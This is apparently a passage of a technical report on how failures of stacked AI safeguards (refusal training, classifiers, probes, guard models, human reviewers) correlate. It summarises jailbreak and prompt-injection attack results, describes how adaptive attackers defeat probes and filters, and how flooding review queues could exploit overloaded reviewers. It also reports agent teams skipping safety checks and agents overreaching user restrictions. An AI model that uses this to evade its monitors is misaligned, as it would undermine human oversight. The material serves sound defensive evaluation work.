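Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one project manager and eight coders. In one task, the agents had to build a tool that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The stated goals were to catch nearly every case and to stay within the budget, but no tool could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished tool caught.

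With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' tools caught 35 to 59 percentage points fewer cases than tools built by a single agent. With the other two models, the gap was 5 points or less. The teams were less likely to test the complete tool, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem when they noticed it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours explained it less well.

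Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the finished product's safety, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

These agents were building software, not screening requests, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a stack of safeguards, though the mechanism might. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 10% of harmful requests when working alone. When they work together, each skips half of its checks, assuming the other will do them. If they skip at random and independently, each now misses 55% of harmful requests, and both miss about 30%. Their failures are still independent, yet the joint failure rate is three times the 10% Fréchet upper bound calculated from their solo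 miss rates. The bound still holds if it is calculated from the agents' miss rates when they work together.

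## Which assumptions hold for refusal training?

Refusal training, unlike the other safeguards in a stack, changes the model they protect. A probe reads that model's activations, an output classifier reads its answers, and an added safety instruction alters how readily it refuses. One unusual input can therefore disturb several safeguards at once. The most detailed measurements of such stacks varied with the model and the attacker, so they don't support a fixed sign for the dependence or a range for phi.

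Refusal training and classifiers may also both derive from one company's policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes training meant to align its behaviour with a document called Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the company trains its harm classifiers on synthetic examples generated from another set of written rules. If both documents omit a kind of harm, the model and the classifier could both miss it, even if they work very differently.

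Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques, including the feedback training that teaches models to refuse, against seven general conditions that might defeat them. They tentatively concluded that many of those conditions defeat several techniques. They also cite an experiment in which three standard training methods together failed to remove a harmful behaviour that a particular trigger set off. This is a reason to expect some positive dependence, but their analysis is conceptual and they do not estimate its size.

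### Three quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two open models: Vicuna-7B, which is fairly easy to talk out of refusing, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more readily. An automated attacker pursued 100 harmful goals, knowing which safeguard it faced, and the researchers ran each attack three times with fresh randomness. They separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

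- **Shared goals:** whether an attacker can reach the same harmful goal past each of two safeguards, using a different prompt for each.
- **Shared prompts:** whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt.
- **The assembled stack:** how often an attacker who faces the whole system gets a harmful answer.

The formula linking phi to the joint failure rate applies to the second quantity. The first doesn't bound it, because the prompts differ between safeguards. The third quantity can differ from the other two because the attacker now looks for prompts that defeat all the safeguards together, and because some safeguards change the input that later ones receive.

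The study counts a safeguard as failing when the model gives a harmful answer with that safeguard in place. A filter therefore fails only when it lets the prompt through and the model then complies, so each filter's published failure rate is already its joint failure rate with the model's own refusal. Yang describes every safeguard in the study as a function of the target model, which is right for these outcomes even though the guard model is a separate network and one of the filters uses no model.

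### Overlap in goals

On Vicuna, attacks on two different safeguards overlap about as much as two attacks on the model's refusal alone, so the overlap is not strong evidence by itself that the safeguards share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna three times with no safeguards added, and phi over goals between those runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, with an average of 0.62. For the study's 15 pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model (a classifier that checks both requests and answers), phi was between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair exceeded the no-safeguard average by more than 0.03, which is less than the variation between the runs.

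Much of this overlap comes from difficulty, since some goals are easier to reach than others regardless of the safeguard. After the researchers adjusted for how often their attacks on the unprotected model reached each goal, the average phi for the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the same adjustment lowered phi by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. An analyst therefore can't assume that the share due to difficulty on one model will be the same on another.

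The baseline was unreliable on Llama-2, where the attacker reached only about 15 of the 100 goals with no safeguards added. Phi between runs was 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17 for the three pairs. With only the first two runs, the baseline was 0.50 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. That seemed to confirm the Vicuna result, but the conclusion no longer held once the third run was added.

### Overlap on the same prompts

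The researchers measured the second quantity by giving every safeguard the same 800 prompts, 100 from each attack on a safeguard and 100 from the attack on the unprotected model. These are the results for Vicuna.

| Safeguard added | Prompts blocked | Harmful answers | Phi with the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
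| Filter for odd characters and words | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Instruction to refuse | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

The first filter and the early-layer probe have a phi of 1 with each other because both blocked nothing and passed on the model's own answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison. Without it, a high phi between two safeguards that do nothing could be mistaken for evidence that they share a blind spot.

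The guard model's phi of 0.07 is the highest value possible when one failure rate is 1.4% and the other is 73.5%, so it isn't evidence of near-independence. Every prompt that produced a harmful answer with the guard in place also produced one without it, as we would expect from a safeguard that can only block. Phi is low because the guard blocks nearly everything, so its results vary too little across prompts to correlate strongly with anything that varies more.

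A deployer would rather know how the guard's misses relate to the model's. The guard let through 14 of the 800 prompts (1.75%), and the model gave harmful answers to 11 of those. If the two failed independently, the model's overall harmful-answer rate of 73.5% would predict about 10. The observed count is close to that, but 14 prompts are too few to establish independence. Even if the model had complied with all 14, phi between the guard's misses and the model's would have been only 0.08.

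For a safeguard that only blocks, phi with the unprotected model has a simple meaning. Its square is the factor by which the safeguard multiplies the odds of a harmful answer. This is useful for two results on Llama-2:

- The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its phi was 0.965. It therefore cut the odds of a harmful answer by only about 7%. Nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway.
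- The filter for odd characters and words blocked only 295 prompts, but its phi was 0.52, so it cut the odds by about 73%.

The probe missed almost every prompt that got past the model's refusal. The filter stopped a larger share of those prompts than of prompts in general, so its misses and the model's were negatively dependent. Someone who saw only the block rates would have preferred the probe. These figures come from a single run of each attack, so their uncertainty is unknown.

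### The assembled stack

With the guard model removed, the other six safeguards together let the attacker reach 57% of the goals on Vicuna. Multiplying their separate failure rates would give 14%. A more careful forecast, which counts only the goals on which all six failed when attacked separately, gives 47%. The best single safeguard let the attacker reach 65%, so adding the other five lowered the attacker's success rate by about 7 percentage points. On Llama-2, the six safeguards together let the attacker reach 6.3% of the goals, compared with a forecast of 1.3% and with 5.3% for the best single safeguard.

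Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between forecast and result to interactions between safeguards, but chance differences between attacks could explain much of it. Each attack on unprotected Vicuna reached about 74% of the goals. Given the phi of 0.62 between runs, two such attacks both reached only about 67%. This gap of 7 points arose without any safeguards, and the four pairs of safeguards that the researchers attacked together had gaps of 7 to 9 points. Forecasting from separate attacks is still misleading, because it counts a goal as safe if one attempt fails by chance.

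The results for harmless prompts, which no attacker had modified, give clearer evidence of interaction. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately on Vicuna, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. If every safeguard had judged the original prompt and could only block it, the stack would have refused the same 60.

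The extra refusals happen because two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer. One adds an instruction to refuse. The other runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer from the larger group, either the refusals or the compliant answers. The two-event formula for joint failure therefore doesn't apply to this stack, and phi from separate tests describes events that don't occur in the deployed system.

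Changing the input can also make a model less safe. On 100 prompts written to defeat the voting safeguard, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 42 without the safeguard and 53 with it. The difference may be due to chance, but the safeguard could plausibly cause it. If most of the altered copies of a prompt get compliant answers, the vote replaces the model's refusal of the original prompt with compliance. The rate of harmful answers could then exceed the model's own miss rate, which would otherwise be an upper bound. On Vicuna, the same safeguard reduced harmful answers from 76 to 54 on another set of 100 prompts.

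### When the attacker adapts

Even without an adaptive attacker, refusal rates depend on the task. When Anthropic tested the model without its extra production safeguards, the model failed to refuse about 0.3% of harmful election requests, 9.7% of malicious coding requests and 14.3% of malicious tasks that involved operating a computer. An adaptive attacker can change the population of inputs much more, and does so in response to the safeguards.

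The middle-layer probe on Vicuna blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the prompts that the attacker had adapted to it. The filter for improbable text blocked every prompt in one standard attack but none of the adapted prompts. The rate at which the filter and the model's refusal both failed therefore rose from zero to the model's own miss rate, which is the highest it could be.

The guard model seemed to be an exception until Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second automated attacker, which worked differently and tested about a thirtieth as many prompts.

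| Attacker | Goals reached, unprotected Vicuna | Goals reached, with the guard model | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 3% | 4% |
| Second | 22% | 19% | 87% |

The second attacker did much worse than the first against the model's refusal but much better against the guard, which removed few of its successes and nearly all of the first attacker's. The attackers wrote separate prompts for the two columns, so the ratios aren't miss rates on a fixed set. They do show that a test with one attacker may reveal little about another.

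Human attackers can differ just as much. In one round of testing by Cunningham and colleagues, paid participants made 569,000 queries to a model protected by two classifiers. No participant found a single method that got answers to all the target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside that programme later found general methods, using automated tools and substantial effort.

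Most of the arithmetic for joint failure assumes a fixed distribution of inputs, but it can be adjusted for a limited change. If no group of requests becomes more than k times as common as before, the joint failure rate can't exceed k times its old value, however the safeguards' failures depend on each other. With the joint rate of 1.2% from the earlier test and a k of 3, the limit is 3.6%. But an attacker who finds one prompt that defeats every safeguard can send it repeatedly, which brings the joint failure rate for that attacker's requests close to 100%. No finite k exists for prompts of a kind that the old population didn't contain.

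A sign or range for phi measured on fixed inputs therefore may not hold against an adaptive attacker. The miss rates may also change, and if they do, the Fréchet bounds calculated from them no longer apply. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend naming the attacker alongside any estimate of how different the safeguards' failures are. They would treat an estimate from a weak attacker as a best case.

### Judging the four assumptions

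No general assumption about the sign of the dependence is justified for refusal training. On the same model and prompts, the Llama-2 results show nearly total overlap for one safeguard and negative dependence for another. The sign could also be negative because prompts that get past a classifier may tend to produce less useful answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that two attacks of a kind that older classifiers had missed also lowered a model's score on a science test, from 74% to 32% and 49%. The loss varied a great deal, however, and the researchers expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

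Assuming positive dependence wouldn't lower the worst case. Assuming negative or zero dependence would, but none of these results would support doing so for a new attacker or a new model.

An upper limit on phi is equally hard to defend. On the shared Vicuna prompts, phi ranged from 0.02 to 1.00 across pairs of safeguards, depending mainly on how much each safeguard changed the model's output. Phi is also hard to estimate when failures are rare. On Llama-2, the attacker reached so few goals through the guard model that repeated attacks on that same safeguard gave phi values of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. Deployers with the strongest refusal training will therefore have the least evidence about its dependence on other safeguards.

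A rank correlation needs a score for refusal, such as the share of repeated attempts at a prompt that the model refuses. Testers seldom record such a score, and having one would help little at low miss rates. Scores on ordinary prompts may also be irrelevant to an attack. The middle-layer probe correctly ranked a plain harmful prompt against a harmless one from the same benchmark about 93% of the time, but it scored every adapted prompt on the harmless side of its cut-off.

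Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried the family assumption, fitting a model in which each goal has one hidden, normally distributed difficulty and the safeguards otherwise fail independently. The model was too optimistic about the 15 pairs without the guard model, predicting an average phi of 0.49 when the observed average was 0.585. It was too pessimistic about the six pairs with the guard, predicting about 0.15 when the observed average was 0.06.

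### Results with and without classifiers

Developers sometimes publish the success rate of attacks on a model with and without an added classifier, which is more useful than phi. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. If both figures refer to the same attacks, the classifiers missed about 5% of the attacks that got past the model's refusal. Multiplying this conditional miss rate by 86% gives the exact joint failure rate.

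The same figures leave phi almost unknown, because phi also depends on how many of the attacks that the model refused would have got past the classifiers, which nobody needs to know. Depending on that number, the classifiers' overall miss rate could be anywhere from 4.4% to 18.4%, and phi anywhere from 0.09 down to −0.85. The 5% figure doesn't apply to the running example, because refusal training there misses only 10% of requests, and those may be unusually hard for a classifier too.

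Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, a related problem, show how much a conditional miss rate can vary. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a file. The tests check whether the agent follows an outsider's instructions, rather than whether it refuses a user's harmful request. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes that check such material before the model acts on it.

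| Model | Success without probes | Success with probes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with extended reasoning | 90.9% | 18.2% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with extended reasoning | 56.9% | 12.8% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5, with extended reasoning | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with extended reasoning | 19.5% | 15.8% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, without it | 40.3% | 37.5% | 93% |

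The probes stopped about four-fifths of the successful attacks on one model and under a tenth of those on another. Applying the 20% miss rate from the first row to the last would have predicted a success rate of 8% instead of 37.5%. Both columns cover the same scenarios, but the individual attempts may differ, so the last column only approximates the probes' conditional miss rate.

The protection looks even weaker against repeated attempts. For Claude Fable 5.1, the probes cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36. Which figure matters depends on whether a real attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

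Repeated attempts also matter when no attack succeeds. In another set of 110 scenarios, where the agent used a web browser, 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without extra safeguards and none succeeded with them. If all 1,100 attempts are independent, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the success rate with safeguards. If attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, it's safer to set n to the 110 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of about 2.7% on the share of scenarios where such an attack would succeed.

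Anthropic's system also has a feature that doesn't fit the usual account of joint failure. When a classifier flags some kinds of request, the system may pass them to an older model to answer instead of blocking them. In the coding tests above, without the probes, about 64% of requests to Fable 5.1 went to an older model. All the successful attacks came from that group rather than from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused.

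A request can therefore do harm even if the classifier flags it. Suppose the classifier in the running example sends every harmful request it flags to an older model, which complies with 12% of them. The classifier flags 95% of harmful requests, so 11.4% of all harmful requests get a harmful answer from the older model. That is more than twice the 5% upper bound for the classifier and refusal training. The bound is valid again if a flagged request that another model may answer counts as a classifier miss, as an escalation to a reviewer does. The classifier's miss rate is then far higher than 5%. The older model's answers may do less harm, though, because it is less capable.

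## Which assumptions hold for human review?

In the running example, the human reviewer reads every harmful request and misses 20% of them. Few deployments work that way. A reviewer usually sees only the requests that the classifier escalates, or a sample of the rest. The reviewer can often see the classifier's verdict, and the classifier also determines how many cases the reviewer gets. These conditions affect both the reviewer's miss rate and how much the reviewer's misses overlap with the classifier's.

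### Never shown, or seen and approved

A harmful request can get past a reviewer who never sees it, or past one who sees it and approves it. If the reviewer sees a share e of harmful requests and approves a share a of those:

reviewer's miss rate = (1 − e) + e × a

Better training or a better interface can lower a, but neither changes 1 − e. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, likewise notes that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence.

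The next table leaves refusal training aside. It assumes that the reviewer approves 20% of the harmful requests that arrive, whatever the classifier's verdict.

| Arrangement | Released unseen | Seen and approved | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer sees every request, and either safeguard can block it | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewer decides on requests that the classifier flags, and the rest go through | 5% | 19% | 24% |
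| Classifier blocks what it flags, and the reviewer checks a random tenth of the rest | 4.5% | 0.1% | 4.6% |

Even a perfect reviewer would leave 5% in the second row and 4.5% in the third. The second row is the worst because the reviewer can release requests that the classifier would otherwise have blocked. The running example counts an escalation as a classifier miss, so the classifier in that row stops nothing by itself. The 24% is therefore both the reviewer's miss rate and the joint failure rate.

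Both kinds of miss can be large. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. The volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden actions when a conventional prompt briefly described the next action, and 24.2% when the interface linked the action to the earlier steps behind it. In a separate test, the monitor that supplies those links detected 89.2% of 120 violations. If reviewers saw only the violations that the monitor detected, and approved 24.2% of them, 10.8% of all violations would get through unseen and another 21.6% would get through with a reviewer's approval.

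Checking some unflagged cases makes the system less dependent on the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI's detection rate fell from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that met a target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases. If they also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the number fell from 27 to 25.

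### Is an escalation a catch?

Which assumptions hold for human review depends on what the reviewer does next. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people decided on every action. For another group of 44, a model allowed 8 actions and escalated the other 10, including all 7 that overreached.

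If escalation counted as a catch, that model would have a miss rate of zero. Yet the people who received its escalations approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. The group that decided on every action approved 40.3%, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. Not all of these approvals were serious mistakes. For example, more than 80% of each group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

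Yang's study of rules and model judges had no human reviewers, so it couldn't show how escalations should be counted. The OpenAI judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and each of the other safeguards did so for between 2 and 17. When Yang counted these results as misses instead of catches, five conclusions changed, all of which had favoured the OpenAI judge.

| Result | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
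|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI judge's miss rate | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, an ordinary figure |
| Its phi with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Dangerous actions it catches that the other three judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers when paired with another judge (1.2 to 1.3 for other pairs) | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

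With a human layer, the right figure lies between the two columns. If reviewers approved 46.1% of the judge's escalations, as in Yan's second group, the judge and the reviewers together would let through about 5.3% of the dangerous actions. This is only an illustration, because Yan's approval rate comes from a very different task.

### Lessons from mammography

Researchers faced the same problems more than 20 years ago in breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient, so screening can miss a cancer even if the aid marked it.

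*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) compares two models of this process. In the first, the reader and the aid search separately, so they overlook a feature only if both miss it, and the earlier covariance formula applies. In the second, the reader considers the image and the marks together, and the chance of a wrong decision depends on whether the aid failed. Strigini and colleagues considered the second model safer to use, because readers may not search independently even when told to.

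The second model has an index, t, which is the reader's miss rate on cancers that the aid missed minus the reader's miss rate on cancers that it marked. If p is the aid's overall miss rate and h is the reader's, then:

phi = t × √(p(1 − p) / (h(1 − h)))

A large t suggests that the human defers to the machine, but Strigini and colleagues warn that it can also arise if some cancers are hard for both the human and the machine to detect.

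Separating the two explanations requires readers who never see the marks. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the aid's marks and 19 others judged the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers, chosen so that the aid had failed on 20 of them.

| Cancers, by the aid's result | Missed by readers without marks | Missed by readers with marks |
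|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 10% | 19% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 34% | 47% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 54% | 79% |

The readers who did not see the aid's marks missed about 43% of the cancers that the aid had missed and 10% of the others, so t was 33 percentage points and phi was about 0.33. With the marks, t was about 42 points and phi about 0.40. Most of the association was therefore present without any deference to the aid.

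Phi doesn't show how much worse the readers did with the marks. Their overall miss rate rose from 32% to 48%, and the share of cancers that both the reader and the aid missed rose from about 29% to 41%. That 41% exceeds the upper Fréchet bound of 32% calculated from the unaided miss rate. A deployer who tests reviewers blind and then shows them the machine's verdict can't rely on the bound from the blind test.

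The size of this effect is uncertain because Alberdi and colleagues didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, and because the readers with marks had previously used the aid on cases where it performed much better. Some of the cancers were probably invisible on film, but excluding six of those still left miss rates of 27% without marks and 39% with them.

*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) avoided the problem of unmatched groups by reanalysing a trial in which 50 readers had judged 180 cases both with and without the aid. The original trial had found no significant average effect. The reanalysis estimated that the aid raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, and lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval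 3.4 to 25.7) among the six most discriminating. The analysis was exploratory and six readers are very few, but the pattern matters for joint failure because most of the aid's failures were on the harder cancers. *The message matters* cites later experiments with a similar result, in which correct marks reduced misses and failed marks raised them above the unaided level.

### Copying the verdict

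Deference makes the reviewer's failures more positively dependent on the classifier's, and it can do so while lowering the reviewer's overall miss rate. Suppose the classifier misses 5% of requests, and the reviewer copies its verdict 30% of the time and otherwise judges independently with a 20% miss rate. Copying lowers the reviewer's overall miss rate from 20% to 15.5%. But the reviewer now misses 44% of the requests that the classifier misses, so the joint failure rate rises from 1% to 2.2%.

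Copying a correct flag from the classifier helps when the reviewer makes the final decision. If either safeguard can block a request on its own, copying a correct flag adds nothing because the classifier has already blocked the request, and copying a miss removes the second chance to catch it. The second arrangement therefore gives a good case for hiding the classifier's verdict from the reviewer.

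People are most likely to repeat the machine's mistakes when those mistakes are hard to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some figures contained planted errors. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Participants also rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct value for each one they rejected, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Because everyone saw the suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made unaided.

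In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content using AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing the right legal provision were about ten times higher when the wrong suggestion was out of scope than when it was a near miss. The form of assistance also affected how well they coped with wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that over-reliance on automated outputs appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Each deployer would therefore have to measure its own equivalent of the 30% in the example above.

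### Workload

Reviewers can miss more during busy periods, when the classifier may also do unusually badly or unusually well. *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that heavy workloads impair content moderators' attention and judgment. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people monitor AI agents varies with time pressure, fatigue, trust and perceived risk. Neither finding shows whether the dependence between a tired reviewer's misses and a classifier's is positive or negative.

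Suppose half of all harmful requests arrive in busy periods, and the reviewer and the classifier fail independently within each period.

| | Quiet half | Busy half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer misses | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Surge of unfamiliar attacks: classifier misses | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Surge of unfamiliar attacks: both miss | 0.05% | 3.15% | 1.6% |
| Surge of familiar attacks: classifier misses | 9% | 1% | 5% |
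| Surge of familiar attacks: both miss | 0.45% | 0.35% | 0.4% |

If the classifier and the reviewer failed independently, the joint failure rate would be 1%. An unfamiliar attack raises that rate because both safeguards do badly at once. A flood of requests that the classifier easily recognises lowers it, because the reviewer is overloaded when the classifier is least likely to fail. But an attacker could exploit this by flooding the queue with obvious requests and then sending one that the classifier doesn't recognise.

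The experiments above provide little evidence about fatigue. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes and those of Hossain and colleagues about 20, whereas a moderator may work through a queue all day.

### Different information and expertise

A reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks, such as why a customer needs a certain chemical. This could make the reviewer's misses less correlated with the classifier's, or even negatively correlated. In three recent studies, people and models judged the same items separately.

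- *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used questions about AI safety and took the most common answer of three people. The people and the model Sonnet were both wrong on about 22% of items, compared with 13% under independence.
- *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how well people and four models spotted synthetic evidence among 999 images.
- *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared two fine-tuned models, working together, with the majority view of 48 experts on 89 research pitches. Both sides were wrong on 20 pitches, and independence would predict about 19.

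| Study | Phi between people and models | Phi between models |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| *Can You Trust What You See?* | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
| *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* | 0.03 | – |

A person therefore seems to add more than a second model would, but these results don't support assuming negative dependence, which is also hard to create. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated. Prompting the models to correct for human errors, take a contrarian view or rely on different information made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

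The advantage of extra information also disappears if the reviewer gets all of it from the machine. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, a complete log of the agent's earlier steps, together with the user's restriction, lowered unsafe approvals from 55% to 32.5%. If the system that compiles the log fails to record a step, neither the reviewer nor any classifier that reads the same log will see it.

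### The forecasting comparison

People's forecasting errors seem to be much less correlated than those of language models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

This is weak evidence about missed harms, partly because of how Spiro measured errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Both forecasters' errors on a question include the same outcome, and this alone raises the correlation between them. Suppose two forecasters pick their probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the events happen. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors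 is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86. This is higher than the correlation Spiro found.

The range for people comes from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions, so the two figures may not be comparable. Forecasters also err in both directions about uncertain events, whereas a reviewer who misses a harmful request overlooks something that is already there. And a deployer who pairs a person with a classifier needs to know how people's errors relate to a machine's rather than to each other's.

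Yan's data are more relevant to a stack with two human reviewers. Two people from the group that decided on every action would both approve the same overreaching action about 20% of the time, compared with 16% under independence, which gives a phi of about 0.14. All of that excess comes from the airport call, without which the joint rate is slightly below the rate expected under independence.

### What a deployer can assume

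Positive dependence is a reasonable assumption when a reviewer judges the same material as the classifier, especially when the reviewer can see the classifier's verdict. Workload and private information could weaken or reverse this dependence, but nothing above justifies assuming the negative dependence that a deployer needs.

The values of phi between people and models, from 0.03 to 0.41, aren't a safe range either, because they cover errors of every kind instead of only misses and none comes from harmful requests. Even if 0.41 were a defensible upper limit, the classifier and the reviewer could jointly miss 4.6% of requests, barely below the 5% that their miss rates allow. Any limit on phi also has to be paired with a miss rate from the same arrangement, since showing the reviewer the classifier's verdict changes both.

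Reviewers usually give a verdict, but a deployer could ask for a graded judgment, as in the mammography trials. A rank correlation based on those judgments would almost certainly leave the bounds for this pair unchanged. A copula family is even harder to justify, because a reviewer who copies some verdicts and judges the rest follows two different processes, and the mix changes with the interface and the workload.

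### A blinded test on shared cases

A deployer can measure the overlap directly by having reviewers judge requests without seeing the classifier's verdict. Joint failures can occur only among requests the classifier misses, so the test should include as many of those as possible.

Suppose the classifier misses 200 of 4,000 harmful requests. Reviewers then judge those 200, plus a random 200 of the 3,800 it caught, without knowing which are which. They miss 70 of the first group (35%) and 38 of the second (19%).

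- **Sign:** the gap is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 7 to 25, so the dependence is positive.
- **Phi:** the formula from the mammography work gives about 0.09, with a range of about 0.04 to 0.13.
- **Joint failure rate:** the estimate is 5% × 35%, or 1.75%. The exact interval for 70 out of 200 gives about 1.4% to 2.1%, taking the classifier's 5% as known.

These intervals assume that every judgment is independent. But one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses, so the test needs a good number of reviewers, and the analysis has to allow for differences between them. The test also needs harmless requests in roughly the proportion reviewers see at work. A set in which half the requests are harmful is much cheaper to run, but it may make reviewers more suspicious than usual.

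If reviewers normally see the verdict, the deployer should randomly assign a second group of reviewers to judge the same requests with the verdict shown. Suppose that group also misses 100 of the 200 requests the classifier missed. The joint failure rate is then 2.5%, and the rise in the reviewers' miss rate on those requests, from 35% to 50%, measures the effect of showing the verdict. A third group could work at the pace of a busy period. The deployer should use the result from whichever group matches the real conditions, and count as misses any requests that reviewers never see.

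*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a similar audit for clinicians and language models, using each site's own cases. A site can run this audit only if someone can establish the right answer for each case, and it has to repeat the audit after every change, which is hardest when the vendor updates the model often.
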